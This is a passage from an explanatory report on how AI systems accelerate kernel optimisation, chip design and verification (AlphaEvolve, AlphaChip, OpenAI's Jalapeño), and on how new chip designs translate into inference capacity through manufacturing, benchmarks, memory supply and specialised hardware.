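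The evidence is still weak. OpenAI gives no method for any of these figures, doesn't describe the old kernels, and has a commercial interest in showing that its models are good engineers. It is also unclear how much the gains increase the number of AIs a chip can run. A chip that generates tokens 20% faster can't run 20% more AIs if it still spends much of its time on prefill.

### Leaner models

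The same post contains the clearest case of an AI improving a model's design. GPT‑5.6 Sol redesigned its own draft model for speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then started the training run and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that the efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%.

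In the earlier example, a draft model writes four tokens at a time, each taking a tenth as long as a pass through the large model, and the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each one. A 15% gain would require raising the acceptance rate to about 87% or cutting the drafting time by nearly half.

A draft model is an unusually good target for this kind of search because it is small, so each experiment takes little compute, and its speed and acceptance rate provide an automatic score. It also can't make the answers worse, because the large model checks every token. The main model has none of these advantages. OpenAI's post gives no figure for any savings from AI-led changes to the main model's architecture.

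Google's customers have reported speed-ups on other kinds of models. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformer models and doubled the speed of training while improving quality. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers as saying that the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reports about a 4-fold speed-up in training and running its models of the forces between atoms. These are testimonials on Google's own pages, with no details of the baseline. A model that one company built for its own use also probably had more inefficiencies left to fix than a leading language model would.

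Anthropic has tested Claude on more open-ended research, though its aim was safety rather than efficiency. Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and an automated search for more efficient architectures would face the same problem.

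### What engineers would have found anyway

None of these companies has published a comparison with a similar team working on the same system without AI. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Several of the changes, such as restructuring a loop and removing a needless conversion, are standard techniques that a good specialist with enough time might have tried. Google's existing design tools also independently caught AlphaEvolve's one early change to a TPU circuit. But the 23% gain on the Gemini kernel was over a rule that experts had worked out by hand, and the encryption code was already the best that specialists had published.

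People also did a large part of the work by choosing the problems, writing the evaluators and reviewing the results. Gorantala and colleagues still have a programmer check the best program before it enters the library, because automatically proving that two programs do the same thing remains an unsolved research problem. OpenAI built special software to check GPT‑5.6 Sol's kernels. Amdahl's law applies here as well. If writing a kernel used to take nine days and reviewing it takes one day, an AI that writes kernels instantly makes the whole process only ten times as fast. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

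The clearest contribution is speed. According to the white paper, the AI cut the engineering time for the Gemini kernel from several months to days, although the announcement gives the original time as weeks. If people would have found the same improvement later, the AI's contribution is the extra output until then. Suppose a new chip is used for 18 months, and careful tuning raises its output by 20%. If experts need four months to tune it and an AI needs a week, the chip's total output is about 4% higher with the AI than with the experts.

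The full 20% is attributable to the AI only where nobody would otherwise have done the tuning. A lot of tuning falls into this category. Meta maintains thousands of kernel variants, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes many of the old optimisations obsolete. No company has enough kernel specialists to tune every operation for every chip, so most untuned code is code where an expert's time would cost more than the tuning would save. As AI makes tuning cheaper, more of that code becomes worth improving, but each piece tends to account for a smaller share of the total running time.

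## AI systems that help design chips

Engineers write much of a chip's design as code, so language models can work on it much as they work on kernels. They can help design a chip that does more calculations for the same power or area of silicon. Even without improving any particular chip, they can make the design process quicker and cheaper, so that a company can release new generations more often or make a chip for one kind of model that would otherwise not repay its cost.

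### The steps of a chip design

Architects first decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory a chip will have, and how data will move between them. Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies what each circuit calculates in each tick of the chip's clock and where it stores the result. Verification checks that the code does what the architects intended.

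A synthesis program turns the code into a list of gates, the tiny circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR. It builds them from a library of ready-made patterns called standard cells. Other programs find a position for every component and a path for every wire. After a last round of checks, known as sign-off, the company sends the layout to the factory, a step engineers call tape-out.

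| Step | How engineers score the result | What AI now does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulated speed on the intended work | Explores options, designs small processors | Set the aims, accept the trade-offs |
| Circuit code | Correct outputs, then power, speed and area | Rewrites arithmetic circuits | Choose what to improve, review changes |
| Verification | How much of the behaviour they have tested or proved | Shortens the cycle of testing and repair | Define correct behaviour |
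| Synthesis | Area, delay and power of the gates | Searches for good settings | Set the targets |
| Placement and wiring | Wire length, congestion, late signals | Places large blocks | Choose a layout and answer for it |
| Sign-off | Pass or fail | Little so far | Decide whether to manufacture |

Synopsys and Cadence sell most of the software for these steps, and both have offered AI-assisted tools for several years. Chip designers describe the quality of a design by its power, performance and area (PPA).

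### Smaller arithmetic circuits

Google tried AlphaEvolve on the Verilog for a TPU's matrix multiplication unit. The 2025 white paper reports that AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers never takes more than 9 bits, so if the code reserves 12, three of them always hold zero. TPU designers confirmed that the shorter version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Google's existing tools also found the same saving, so the change probably didn't improve the finished chip.

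The May 2026 update *AlphaEvolve* reported that the system was regularly used in TPU design. In it, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes one of the system's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. Google hasn't published how much the circuit saves or said whether it is the circuit from 2025.

AI was designing arithmetic circuits before language models were good enough to do it. Nvidia used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many options and learns from their scores. In 2022 the company reported that a 64-bit adder designed this way took 25% less area than one designed by a commercial tool, at the same speed. It also reported that its H100 generation of chips contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

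The most detailed recent figures are for Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI (2026) developed with the chip company Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026. OpenAI estimates that its models' suggestions cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% in the matrix unit, which multiplies matrices. One redesigned multiplier took about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles. The models tried different logic and different ways of dividing a calculation between cycles, which let circuits share hardware and store fewer intermediate results. These changes work in the first manufactured chips.

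OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people had already optimised these components before the models worked on them. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him crediting the models with "massive area reductions" and reports that designers would have needed weeks to find the same changes.

If a matrix unit shrinks by 10%, 11% more of them fit in the same space. The saving across the whole chip is smaller, because memory, wiring and links to other chips take up much of the chip. OpenAI hasn't published how much space each part uses. If matrix units filled 30% of Jalapeño and vector units 10%, the two savings would free 4.3% of the chip.

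OpenAI has since applied its models to AMD's chip designs. On AMD's leading GPU, the models found improvements in power, performance and area (PPA) of up to 14% over circuits that were already heavily optimised. OpenAI describes this as about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the GPU changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing. It also confirmed single-digit gains on important blocks of its next leading general-purpose processor. However, the 14% figure is the best result, not the average, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines the three measures into one percentage.

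### Designing a whole processor

Rewriting an adder leaves most of a chip's design unchanged. To test models on more of the design, OpenAI gave five of its models two tasks involving PicoRV32 and Ibex, small open-source processors of the kind found inside other devices. In one task, the model received the existing code and had to make the processor faster. In the other, it had to design the processor from written requirements.

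A simulator checked each design's outputs. A design scored zero if it failed a check or took more than 16 times the area of the original. For the rest, OpenAI calculated

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

OpenAI measured instructions per cycle on programs that the models hadn't seen and estimated the length of each cycle with Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. A designer can easily improve one at the expense of the other. For example, a change that completes 20% more instructions per cycle but makes each cycle 25% longer leaves the processor 4% slower. OpenAI set the top score of 1.0 at the speed of the fastest design it observed for each processor.

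GPT‑6.2 Astra, the newest model in the test, had the highest average on both processors and used about 112,000 tokens per attempt. At 35 tokens per second, an AI would write that much in under an hour. All five models did better at designing a processor from requirements than at improving existing code.

This second result is less impressive because, as OpenAI suggests, a model starting from requirements could leave out features of the original that did little for speed on the test programs, such as some instructions and the counters that engineers use to measure performance. The generous area limit also favours designs that would be bad for an AI chip, since a circuit that is twice as fast but four times as large produces half as much output per square millimetre. The test shows that models can now make many connected design decisions and get a working processor, but a production design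 would have to meet much tighter limits.

### Why verification is the hard step

A developer can fix faulty software and release the fix the same day, but a fault in a finished chip may require a new layout and another wait for the factory to make it. In 1994 customers discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a table in the circuit was missing a few entries. Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips.

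Testing every case is impossible for all but tiny circuits. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. Most circuits also store information, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A circuit with only 100 bits of storage can be in more than 10³⁰ states.

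Engineers can avoid this problem when they rewrite an existing circuit. A program called an equivalence checker can prove mathematically that the old and new versions give the same output for every input. In the work for AMD, OpenAI's model used Synopsys tools to confirm that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour, and then to evaluate its power, performance and area. Most of the published gains come from rewritten arithmetic, partly because the old circuit defines the correct behaviour, a program can check the new circuit against it, and the new circuit's area provides a score.

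A new chip design has no earlier version to compare it with, so people have to write down what it should do and test it against that description. The description has to cover rare cases, such as two requests reaching the same memory at the same moment. If the description is wrong, a wrong design can pass. If an AI writes both the circuit and the tests, it may misunderstand the requirements the same way in both, and the tests would then miss the error. A gap in the tests like the one that let GPT-5.5's faulty ReLU kernel pass could let a faulty chip design reach the factory.

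OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with shortening the chip's verification cycles but gives no figure. For sign-off, the team used the industry's standard programs, which calculate, for example, whether every signal arrives in time and whether neighbouring wires disturb each other. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom’s Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that there is "no real alternative today" to these programs.

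A design can also pass every check and still be worse than it could be. A revised version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, although it isn't clear whether people or AI caused the original's shortcomings.

OpenAI is working with Synopsys to train a model, GPT‑Synopsys, to use design software as an expert would. Such a model could run many more checks during design, and the results would still come from a separate program that engineers already trust.

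### AlphaChip and the placing of blocks

Google's best-known AI system for chip design works on a later step, positioning existing circuits on the silicon. A TPU has dozens of blocks, and a single block can contain millions of components. The largest components, called macros, are mostly memories. Their positions largely determine how far signals travel. Long wires use more power, and signals on them may arrive too late.

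AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, treats placement as a game. As Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains, it starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a score when the layout is complete. In simplified form, the score is

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how crowded the components are. The weights λ and γ set how much each counts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts AlphaChip's neural network to favour the choices that led to good scores.

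Laying out the wires for every attempt would take too long, so the program estimates their length. For each group of connected components, it finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width and height. Three connected components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so their estimated wire length is 7.

Google's TPU engineers didn't care about this estimate. Anna Goldie, who created AlphaChip with Azalia Mirhoseini, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI* that the engineers were "kind of angry" when the team presented it. They wanted to know the actual wire length, the number of late signals, the power and the area. The researchers worked with them on fast estimates of congestion and density, then used a commercial tool to check that layouts with good scores also did well on the engineers' own measures.

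Google DeepMind pre-trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs before using it on a new one. The company claims that AlphaChip has produced layouts for every TPU generation since 2020, and that it takes hours to make layouts at least as good as those that take people weeks or months. According to Google's charts, AlphaChip's wires were on average 3.2% shorter than those in the TPU team's layouts on 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 4.5% shorter on 15 blocks of the v5p, and 6.2% shorter on 25 blocks of the next generation, Trillium. Shorter wires save some power and time, but a 6% reduction in wire length doesn't make a chip 6% faster.

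Some of AlphaChip's layouts look odd to engineers, who tend to line macros up in rows. AlphaChip arranged some macros in curves and rings, which shortened the wires but would have been complicated and risky to design by hand. Each block of a TPU has a person or small team who must accept its layout and is responsible for any fault in it. Goldie says they chose AlphaChip's version only when it was better on every measure.

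AlphaChip lays out a chip's blocks in hours, though press reports have sometimes mistakenly credited it with cutting the whole design of a chip from years to hours. By Amdahl's law, if layout takes three months of a two-year project, doing it instantly still leaves 21 months of work.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers have disputed whether AlphaChip is better than older methods since soon after *Nature* published the work in 2021. A group at Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee wrote a paper in 2022 arguing that simpler methods did as well or better. One was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that don't, so that it doesn't settle too soon on a mediocre layout. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it didn't meet the company's standards.

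In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, tested the method on public chip designs after rebuilding the parts Google hadn't released. In most of their comparisons, simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence produced better layouts. They also found that Google's program used starting positions from a commercial design tool, which the *Nature* paper hadn't disclosed. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that the paper had used weak baselines. The TPU blocks and the engineers' layouts were secret, so outsiders couldn't repeat the main comparison.

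Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean published a reply in November 2024. Their main objection was that the San Diego group had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which was designed to learn from experience with earlier chips. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many processes to generate practice layouts and half as many GPUs, had stopped training too early, and had tested on chips that used older manufacturing technology than Google's. They replied that AlphaChip used the starting positions only to group small components, and that results were no worse without them.

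*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and Kahng's favourable 2021 commentary was retracted. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method, and the paper has not been retracted.

The objection about pre-training is strong because learning from earlier chips is AlphaChip's main supposed advantage. But Google didn't release a pre-trained version until September 2024, so the San Diego group couldn't have used it. A convincing test would give a pre-trained AlphaChip and the best commercial tools the same recent blocks and the same computing budget, and have an independent group measure the finished layouts. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are useful to the TPU team, but weaker evidence of how much worse the chips would have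 been if Google had put the same effort into another method.

### How much time AI saved on Jalapeño

OpenAI announced that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is the fastest for any advanced chip of this type. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the nine months covered only the time from the first circuit code to manufacturing, and getting from an initial architecture to a first chip took just under 20 months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of the work, including hiring, to mid-2024.

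Ho compares the nine months with an old norm of 18 months to two years. OpenAI's team halved the time if that norm covers the same steps, but 20 months is unremarkable if it covers a whole project. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives 18 to 36 months as the time needed to design a chip for the most advanced factories.

AI was only one reason for the speed. OpenAI claims only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". The team avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips, and Broadcom did most of the physical design. But OpenAI started with no existing circuits, and its team averaged fewer than 100 people.

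The models also improved a great deal during the project. OpenAI says it first used them in early 2025, when it had o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Engineers did much of the work in XLS, an open-source tool that suited language models well because it takes code resembling ordinary software and turns it into Verilog. By the end, predecessors of GPT‑6 Astra could work directly in Verilog and came close to running some of the design tools by themselves. A team starting today would have the stronger models from the first day, so AI may now save more time than it did on Jalapeño. Ho expects later chips to take less time than they would without AI, but he doesn't promise that each will take nine months.

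AI also shortened the time between receiving the first chips and having useful software for them. After samples arrived in May 2026, OpenAI's models took about 40 hours to raise the speed of an attention kernel from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit. The first version was evidently untuned, so the final speed matters more than the near 290-fold increase. On selected parts of GPT‑OSS, an open model from OpenAI, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. The team also got three other open models running well within two months, though it hadn't originally planned for them.

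### Cheaper designs and specialised chips

Sequoia Capital, an investment firm with a stake in AI chip design, estimates that designing a chip costs $450 million to $500 million with a 5-nanometre manufacturing process and $600 million to $650 million with the newer 3-nanometre process. Labour makes up 50% to 70% of the cost.

Design costs hardly matter for a chip that a company makes in large numbers. A $600 million design adds $600 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million, compared with the $15,000 that Dean projected for owning one H100-equivalent in 2027. If the company makes only 10,000, it adds $60,000 to each. If labour is 60% of the design cost and AI halves the labour cost, the design costs $420 million, which saves $180 per chip in the first case and $18,000 in the second. Cheaper design therefore matters most for specialised chips made in small numbers. Even with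 free labour, though, the remaining costs of $180 million to $300 million would add at least $18,000 to each of 10,000 chips.

Faster design also makes specialised chips more useful. A chip for one kind of model can leave out whatever that model doesn't need, but if the chip takes two or three years to design, developers may be using a different kind of model by the time it's ready. For example, DeepSeek has cut the cache its models need per token several hundredfold, so a chip with memory sized for its first model would suit its latest badly. Mirhoseini argues that faster design would let companies develop chips and models together.

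She and Goldie founded Ricursive Intelligence to do this. At its launch, the company said it aimed to use AI at every stage of chip design, so that AI designs better chips and the chips train better AI (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, reports that it had fewer than ten employees at the time and quotes Goldie's aim of cutting the design cycle from years to weeks.

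Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the company wants to optimise a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. In October 2026 Goldie spoke of what would become possible if a chip took only a week to design. *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, from the Swedish electronics magazine etn, describes a narrower target for the company, covering the steps from synthesis to sign-off. Architecture, circuit code and the main verification come before those steps, so designing a chip in a week would be possible only if AI shortened the earlier work as well.

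Ricursive's results so far are in software. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted in January 2026 that the company had neither a commercial chip nor public benchmarks, and it has not announced a finished chip since. It has released Ripple-65B, an open language model that DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* describes as a general-purpose version of the model in the company's design platform. Ripple-65B scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of an American open model with nearly eight times as many parameters. However, Terminal-Bench tests software tasks, so a good score doesn't show that the model can design a chip.

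Even a company that can design a chip in nine months may not want a new one that often. OpenAI has a second generation close to tape-out and a third in development, but Ho doubts that it will keep producing chips at Jalapeño's pace. Manufacturing technology doesn't advance that quickly, and he sees no point in replacing a whole fleet for a chip that is only 2% better.

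## How a better chip design becomes more AI workers

A finished chip design adds no AI workers until factories make the chips and operators install them and tune software for them. OpenAI completed the design of its inference chip, Jalapeño, in November 2025. According to Shan and colleagues, production will increase during 2027, and most of the chips will arrive near the end of that year.

### From tape-out to running AIs

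After tape-out, a factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer, which takes roughly three months for an advanced chip. Another plant cuts the wafers into pieces called dies and packages each one next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights and KV caches. Engineers then test samples and adapt software to them while the factory prepares for volume production.

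Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, went through these steps at about the same time:

| Stage | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out, including the packaging | November 2025 | October 2025 |
| First published speed tests | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| First deliveries or deployment | Planned for the end of 2026 | August 2026 |

Jalapeño's first samples arrived in May 2026, six months after tape-out. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, the chip will go into use about 13 months after tape-out. The revised version was still at the factory in August.

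*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes new chip designs from new manufacturing technology. A factory can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia immediately. New manufacturing equipment has to be built and installed first, which takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

Production problems can add to these times. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) forecast that customers would receive samples and small numbers of AMD's first 72-chip rack in late 2026, but that manufacturing delays meant the rack would do its first production work only by the second quarter of 2027. Nvidia had trouble with the copper connections in its first Blackwell racks. Its Rubin racks have simpler trays without internal cables, so production should increase faster.

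Operators also need electricity for the racks. Shan and colleagues report that waiting for a grid connection often takes longer than either making the chips or constructing the building. Some operators install gas turbines on site to avoid the wait. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for output per watt because electric power, not money or floor space, currently limits its data centres.

Software tuning starts with the first sample chips and continues for months after the chips are installed. How long it takes depends partly on how much the new chip resembles the old one. Hopper's kernels didn't run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels from the first day, although not at full speed. Jalapeño had no earlier software, but with AI models writing much of the code, its output more than doubled at some speeds in less than two weeks.

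### What recent generations delivered

SemiAnalysis runs open models on real hardware for its InferenceX benchmark and publishes the script used to produce each result. Each request in the tests below has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The gain from a new chip depends heavily on how fast each session has to run, so the table shows the gain at two or more speeds, in tokens per second per user.

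| Newer system | Older or rival system | Measure | Gain for slower sessions | Gain for faster sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Hopper | Tokens per dollar | 9.7-fold at 40 | 65-fold at 116 |
| Rubin rack | GB300 Blackwell rack | Tokens per megawatt | About 2-fold up to 100 | About 4-fold at 200, 5.4-fold at 300 |
| Rubin rack | GB200 Blackwell rack | Tokens per dollar | About 1.5-fold up to 100 | About 3-fold at 200 |
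| Google's TPUv7 | B200 Blackwell server | Tokens per dollar | 1.5-fold at 20 | 1.2-fold at 100 |

The Hopper comparison comes from Patel and colleagues, and the two Rubin ones come from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). All three comparisons used DeepSeek R1. The Rubin measurements are less reliable than the rest because CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, made them on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis has not verified them.

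The largest ratios occur at speeds the older system can barely reach. To serve each user at 300 tokens per second, a GB300 rack has to run very small batches, so its total output falls sharply. Rubin can still run larger batches at that speed. An operator who wants as many AIs as possible would run them more slowly, and at those lower speeds Rubin can run roughly twice as many per megawatt.

The gain per dollar is smaller than the gain per megawatt because Rubin costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running one Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200.

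TPUv7 gets its advantage mainly from price. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares it with Nvidia's B200 on Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per second for each user, a TPU processed 9,364 tokens per second in total, about 5% more than the B200's 8,903. The 50% advantage per dollar comes mainly from the B200's hourly price, which is about 1.4 times as high. The TPU therefore helps a buyer with a fixed budget but does little for one with a fixed number of chips. In this test, both chips used 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips are still ahead in 4-bit arithmetic, which TPUv7 has no circuits for.

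Agents' long histories could change these results. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on AgentX, the test that replays coding agents' sessions. IT Brief New Zealand reported in August 2026 that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed Nvidia's AgentX results.

### How much of the gain is software

Nvidia and CoreWeave announced a tenfold gain per megawatt for Rubin over Blackwell at about 150 tokens per second, comparing Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Against a GB300 running July 2026 software, Rubin's lead at that speed is somewhere between twofold and fourfold.

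The cost figures allow a cleaner separation, because they compare Rubin with the same GB200 rack at two dates. At 200 tokens per second, Rubin was 5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 with 2025 software and 3 times cheaper than the GB200 with July 2026 software. Software had therefore made the GB200 about 1.7 times as productive:

5 = 1.7 (software) × 3 (new chip)

At low speeds, software contributes a gain of about 1.4-fold and the chip about 1.5-fold, for a total of a little over 2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for nearly half of the gain at low speeds and about a third at 200 tokens per second. This split is approximate because CoreWeave measured the 2025 results and SemiAnalysis measured the later ones. The chip's share should grow as engineers learn to use Rubin.

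Software improvements raise a chip's output fastest when the chip is new. With the serving software SGLang, the B200's output doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. The older H200, running Nvidia's serving software, didn't improve over about the same period, because its kernels were already close to the hardware's limit on the model tested.

An old chip can also fall behind on new models because nobody optimizes their software for it. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes Hopper's poor results on that model partly to missing kernels. A comparison of Hopper and Blackwell on Kimi K3 would therefore overstate the gain from the newer chip's design, because some engineering work could have improved Hopper's results.

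### What design can change

Nvidia made Hopper and Blackwell with closely related versions of the same manufacturing process, so better transistors explain little of the difference between them. Blackwell uses more silicon per chip, has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and comes in racks that link 72 chips instead of 8. At the fastest speed that Patel and colleagues compared, GB300 racks produced 65 times as much output per chip as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers. Switching only the GB300s to 4-bit raised this to 100 times, a further gain of about 1.5 times.

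The B200 server and the GB200 rack use the same generation of chip, so comparing them isolates the effect of linking more chips. At 60 tokens per second for each user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as each chip in the server. At 130, the rack had almost no advantage, because small batches fit within eight chips. Racks can even cost more per token. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $1.41 for an eight-chip B300 server and $2.10 for a GB300 rack.

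Jalapeño and Rubin, by contrast, come from different designers but use the same TSMC process and dies of similar size. The revised Jalapeño performs 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per second at 700 watts, or 19 trillion FLOP per second per watt. A Rubin die performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Their peak efficiencies are nearly the same, which suggests that the manufacturing process largely determines peak efficiency.

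Design has more influence on how close a chip gets to its peak. Jalapeño's designers gave each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory and removed many of the small fixed delays that slow down GPUs. On DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding, the first version of Jalapeño reached 700 tokens per second for one user, while the GB300 reached 169. At maximum throughput, where delays matter less, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times Blackwell's throughput per watt on three open models.

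The comparison with Blackwell favors Jalapeño, because Blackwell uses older memory and an older process. Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with CoreWeave's Rubin results. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar, even though only Rubin was using speculative decoding. The software for both chips was still immature. OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño figures, although SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab.

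### Memory

Chip designers buy HBM from other companies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Much of a new chip's improvement comes from these suppliers. Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast as the GB300's, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the usual increase at two to three times per generation. The delay before data start to arrive hasn't improved.

More bandwidth doesn't help once the memory is full. With 2.8 times the bandwidth, the example chip from earlier could fetch enough data for 230 sessions instead of 50, but its memory would hold only 75. When every session has a long history, the number of AIs the world can run at once depends on how many gigabytes of HBM suppliers make.

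If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, the useful measure of a chip is its output per gigabyte of HBM. A GB300 has 288 GB and a GB200 has 192 GB. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 rack delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is at most 1.9 times as much per gigabyte, so with a fixed supply of HBM, switching to the GB300 would raise total output by less than the per-chip comparison suggests.

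Designers can make the same memory hold more by building chips that read smaller weights. Rubin can read weights that take only 3 bits each. Each 3-bit number selects one of eight values from a small table that 512 weights share, and the table raises the average to 3.125 bits per weight. This shrinks the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,090 GB. The 400 GB this frees would hold the caches of 200 more sessions at 2 GB each. The smaller format could reduce accuracy, because one table has to suit 512 weights, whereas Nvidia's 4-bit format adjusts its scale for every 16.

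### Specialised inference chips

Specialised chips trade some flexibility for efficiency, as Google's TPUs already do to some extent. TPUv7 multiplies matrices on a fixed grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units, which saves energy but leaves part of the grid idle when the matrices are smaller. Llama 3 8B splits its attention calculations into pieces 128 numbers wide, so they can use at most half of the grid. GPT‑OSS uses pieces 64 numbers wide, which can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller blocks, so they lose almost nothing on either model.

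**Large on-chip memory.** Memory on the die is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon. Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip, has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as its predecessor, to keep KV caches close to the arithmetic units. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs a 126 MB cache for a typical agent. The TPU 8i's on-chip memory can hold three such caches, but less than a fifth of a 2 GB cache.

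Cerebras, an American chip company, gets 44 GB of on-chip memory by making one chip from an entire wafer. It reported in 2025 that Artificial Analysis had measured about 2,500 tokens per second for one user on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compared with about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell. But a large model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 800 GB of weights, would fill 19 wafers and leave hardly any room for caches. This design is therefore better at making each AI fast than at running many of them.

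**Separate chips for prefill and decode.** A company could build one chip for prefill, with more arithmetic capacity, and another for decode, with more memory bandwidth. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a prefill chip, Rubin CPX, that uses cheaper memory than HBM. Patel and colleagues found that even with identical Nvidia chips, assigning prefill and decode to separate groups of chips produced more tokens per chip than running both on the same group, at almost every speed.

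An operator with separate chips for prefill and decode can't easily move capacity from one job to the other. Suppose 40 of every 100 chips handle only prefill, and better cache reuse then halves the prefill work. Twenty chips are now idle and poorly suited to decode. OpenAI chose a single design for Jalapeño to avoid this problem, because the balance between input, cached and output tokens had shifted greatly as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then agents.

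**Built-in weights.** The most extreme design stores one model's weights permanently in the circuits, so the chip never fetches them from memory. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built in and claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Taalas rounded many of the weights to 3 bits, which made the model's answers somewhat worse. The operator can make small adjustments to the model but can't replace it, so the chip loses most of its value when a better model comes out.

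The benefit of designing a specialised chip faster depends on how long developers keep using the kind of model it suits. Suppose they use that kind of model for three years, and manufacturing and installation take one year.

| Design time | Months of useful work |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 |
| 9 months | 15 |
| 1 month | 23 |

Halving the 18-month design time makes the chip useful for two and a half times as long. AI can shorten the design time, but manufacturing and installing the chip still takes a year. Taalas avoids much of that year by changing only a couple of the chip's layers for each new model, and says it can turn a model into a chip in two months.

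### Replacing a fleet

New software can reach every compatible chip within weeks, but replacing the chips themselves takes years.

Suppose a company has a fixed power supply, and each year it moves a quarter of that power to new chips that run twice as many AIs per watt. After one year, three quarters of the power runs the old number of AIs and one quarter runs twice as many:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25

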